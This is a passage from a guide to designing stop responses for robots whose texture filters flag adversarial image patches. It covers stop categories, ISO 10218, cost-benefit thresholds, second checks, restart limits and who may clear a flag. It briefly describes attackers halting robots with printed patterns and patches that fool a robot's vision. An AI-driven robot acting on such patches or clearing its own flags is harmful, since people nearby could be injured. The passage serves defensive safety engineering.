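No single stopping response is safe for every robot. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, supporting a load or touching something. The robot may need to reach a less risky state before it stops.

A robot that cuts its power while lifting a box may drop it. If the gripper uses suction, the box can fall when the pump stops, even if the arm stays still. If the arm has already trapped someone's hand, locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped. A robot on a moving base has to brake without tipping over. If its centre of mass is 1.2 m high and 25 cm behind the front wheels, it starts to tip if it brakes harder than about 2 m/s². At that limit it needs 56 cm to stop from 1.5 m/s, so the filter has to raise the alarm at least that far from a person.

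The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for the company's arms. The last column adds what each would mean after a flag.

| Category | What happens | Consequence after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | The stop is uncontrolled, and a powered gripper may release its load |
| 1 | The robot brakes under control, then power goes off | Braking is smoother, but the grip must still survive the loss of power |
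| 2 | The robot brakes under control and power stays on | The robot can keep holding its load and resume quickly |

According to Schneider Electric, the risk assessment and the machine's functions determine which stop categories the machine must provide. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* describes a metal mill that holds a sheet under high tension. An immediate power cut (category 0) could break the sheet because it would still be under tension, while a category 1 stop lets the machine release the tension first. A fire calls for a category 0 stop, though.

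ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), covers the robot itself and has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops. It also covers position holding, limits on stopping time and distance, interlocks and resets for restarting, and moving the robot without drive power, which matters if someone is trapped. The 2025 edition added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that a normal stop should not unintentionally release the load and is meant partly to discourage people from misusing the emergency stop.

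ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the safety of the complete installation. That matters because the same arm needs a different stop depending on what it carries and who can reach it.

None of the headings in Part 1 mentions adversarial images, so a robot can have every required stop and still have no rule for when a suspicious image should trigger one. The standard also applies only to industrial workplaces. It excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, so a household robot needs other rules.

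A texture filter should be able to request a stop but never block or delay one requested by the robot's safety system. It cannot replace a fence, a force limit or a person detector that meets the standard's requirements, because it raises so many false alarms and there is no reliable figure for how many attacks it misses.

### Using the alarm to halt the robot

If every flag stops the robot, anyone can halt it by showing it a busy texture. A patterned scarf or a checkerboard on a phone may be enough, with no need for a model or optimisation. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the logic that halts a robot among an attacker's possible targets. There seem to be no published trials of deliberately setting off a robot's texture filter, but these filters react to harmless objects, which suggests it would be easy.

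If a robot stops whenever it detects a patch, an attacker could use a patch to halt it. This adds little for an attacker standing beside the robot, who could already cover the camera or press the emergency stop. It matters more when the attacker is elsewhere, because a pattern printed on a parcel could halt every robot the parcel passes, and a poster could halt every robot that has it in view.

Graded responses make the attack less rewarding. If a first alarm causes only a two-second hold, the attacker delays the robot by only two seconds, unless a second check also finds something wrong. The second check has to use different evidence from the first. For example, a busy print that creates no robot-like features should pass a check against the joint sensors, so the robot could go back to work. But the robot could also go back to work with a real patch in view if only the texture filter can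 detect that patch. Where a wrong movement could injure someone, one alarm should therefore be enough to stop the robot.

The operator should also limit how many times the robot can restart automatically. After the third stop, the robot should stay where it is and call someone to remove the object. It should not ignore the filter after three false alarms, because an attacker could then show it three harmless patterns followed by the real patch. Setting the filter to ignore part of the table would be just as risky, because an attacker could put a patch there.

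### When is a stop worth its cost?

A simple rule weighs the two kinds of mistake. Stop when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that an attack caused the flag, H is the harm that stopping would avoid if so, and C is the cost of stopping. Equivalently, stop when p is greater than C/H. This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning and not a rule that anyone has tested on robots under patch attack.

In the earlier example of one attack minute in 100 hours, about 1.5% of flags were real. Suppose a warehouse arm works behind a fence, an attack would damage $100 worth of goods on average, and a five-minute stop costs $5. Stopping at a flag would avoid an expected $1.50 of damage, which isn't worth $5. For a robot that hands parts to a person, suppose an attack has a one-in-ten chance of causing an injury valued at $50,000. H is then $5,000, and stopping at the first flag avoids an expected $75 of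 harm for the same $5.

| | Fenced warehouse arm | Robot handing parts to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided if the attack is real, H | $100 | $5,000 |
| Cost of stopping, C | $5 | $5 |
| Stop if p is above | 5% | 0.1% |
| Response to one flag (p = 1.5%) | Hold and run a second check | Stop |
| If the second check agrees (p = 46%) | Stop | Already stopped |

The 46% comes from adding Wang, Li and Xu's joint check, which caught 97.8% of attacked frames and wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean ones. If its errors are independent of the filter's, an alarm from the joint check after one from the filter multiplies the odds of an attack by 97.8/1.7, or about 58. Those rates come from simulations with fixed patches, so an attacker who knows about the joint check could make it less useful.

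At $1 a minute, a two-second hold costs the warehouse about 3 cents. With the stops that sometimes follow, the average cost is about 19 cents per flag, and the procedure avoids about $1.45 of expected damage. So holding and checking is worthwhile even though stopping at every flag isn't. This assumes the hold begins before the damage occurs.

Under the rule, a robot near a person should stop even if the filter raises many false alarms. With 18 separate false alarms an hour, five-minute stops would add up to 90 minutes, more than the hour itself, so the robot couldn't work. The operator would need a better filter, a way to keep people out of the robot's reach or a different robot for the job, and shouldn't solve the problem by ignoring the filter.

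The recommendation changes if stopping is dangerous. Suppose the robot is holding a heavy part over the person's hands, and one abrupt stop in 200 would cause the same $50,000 injury. That risk adds $250 to the average cost of stopping, far more than the $75 of harm that stopping avoids. It would be better to move the part aside slowly with a program that doesn't use the suspect image, then stop.

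The dollar values and the attack rate behind p are invented, but an operator can still work out C/H and ask whether p could plausibly exceed it. A threshold of 0.1% is so low that even a rough estimate of p may be enough to decide. The operator should use the rule only to choose between responses that the risk assessment already permits, because saving production time doesn't make an unacceptable risk of injury acceptable.

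### What to decide in advance

The operator should write down the response before the robot starts work, because there may be less than a second to act after the filter raises a flag. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful model called SafeGate, although it screens written commands instead of images. SafeGate checks a fixed list of rules in order, and the first one that applies decides whether the robot may go ahead, must ask a person or must refuse. The same inputs to that step therefore always produce the same decision, and SafeGate records which rule produced it.

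The written rule for a texture filter should give the alarm threshold for each task and a deadline for every step. The warehouse robot might have two seconds to complete its second check. If no answer arrives in time, the robot should move on to the more cautious response instead of going back to work. The deadline for starting the hold needs to be much shorter, because an attacked gripper can close within seven control steps.

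The rule must also specify who may clear a flag. A robot must not clear its own flag using the camera in doubt. The patch may have fooled the check as well as the policy, and the suspicion score may have fallen only because the robot's arm moved and the patch went out of focus. Independent evidence could come from a depth sensor, which would show that an "arm" is a flat sheet of paper, or from a person who looks directly at the table. Video from the suspect camera is less reliable because a person may also see nothing wrong with a natural-looking patch. Restarting the arm should take a separate, deliberate action after the flag is cleared and everyone is out of reach.

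*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack information, time or authority. The robot should therefore be in a safe state before it calls a person, and show them the flagged region, what it is holding and what it will do if allowed to continue. The person needs authority to keep it stopped even if that delays an order. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. An operator can reduce unnecessary calls by improving the filter, but shouldn't do so by letting the robot wait longer before it asks for help.

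SafeGate also separates questions a user can answer from hazards it has no rule for. A robot with a texture filter could similarly let a worker on the floor remove a cereal box and clear the flag, but allow only the safety engineer to change the threshold or approve a new kind of object.

The record of each flag should include the image before any repair, the filter's score, the joint readings, the commands sent, the response and what the person found. After a few hundred flags, the operator can replace the guess for p with a measured value. If 3 of 200 flags turned out to be attacks, the estimate of p would be 1.5%, though with so few attacks the true value could be between about 0.3% and 4%.

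If the filter crashes or misses its deadline, the robot should treat the missing result as an alarm. Otherwise, an attacker could turn off the protection by crashing the filter. The warehouse arm could hold its position and call someone, while the robot near a person should move to its safe state and stop. Showing the camera a printed test patch at the start of each shift would test whether the filter still raises an alarm and whether the alarm still stops the arm.
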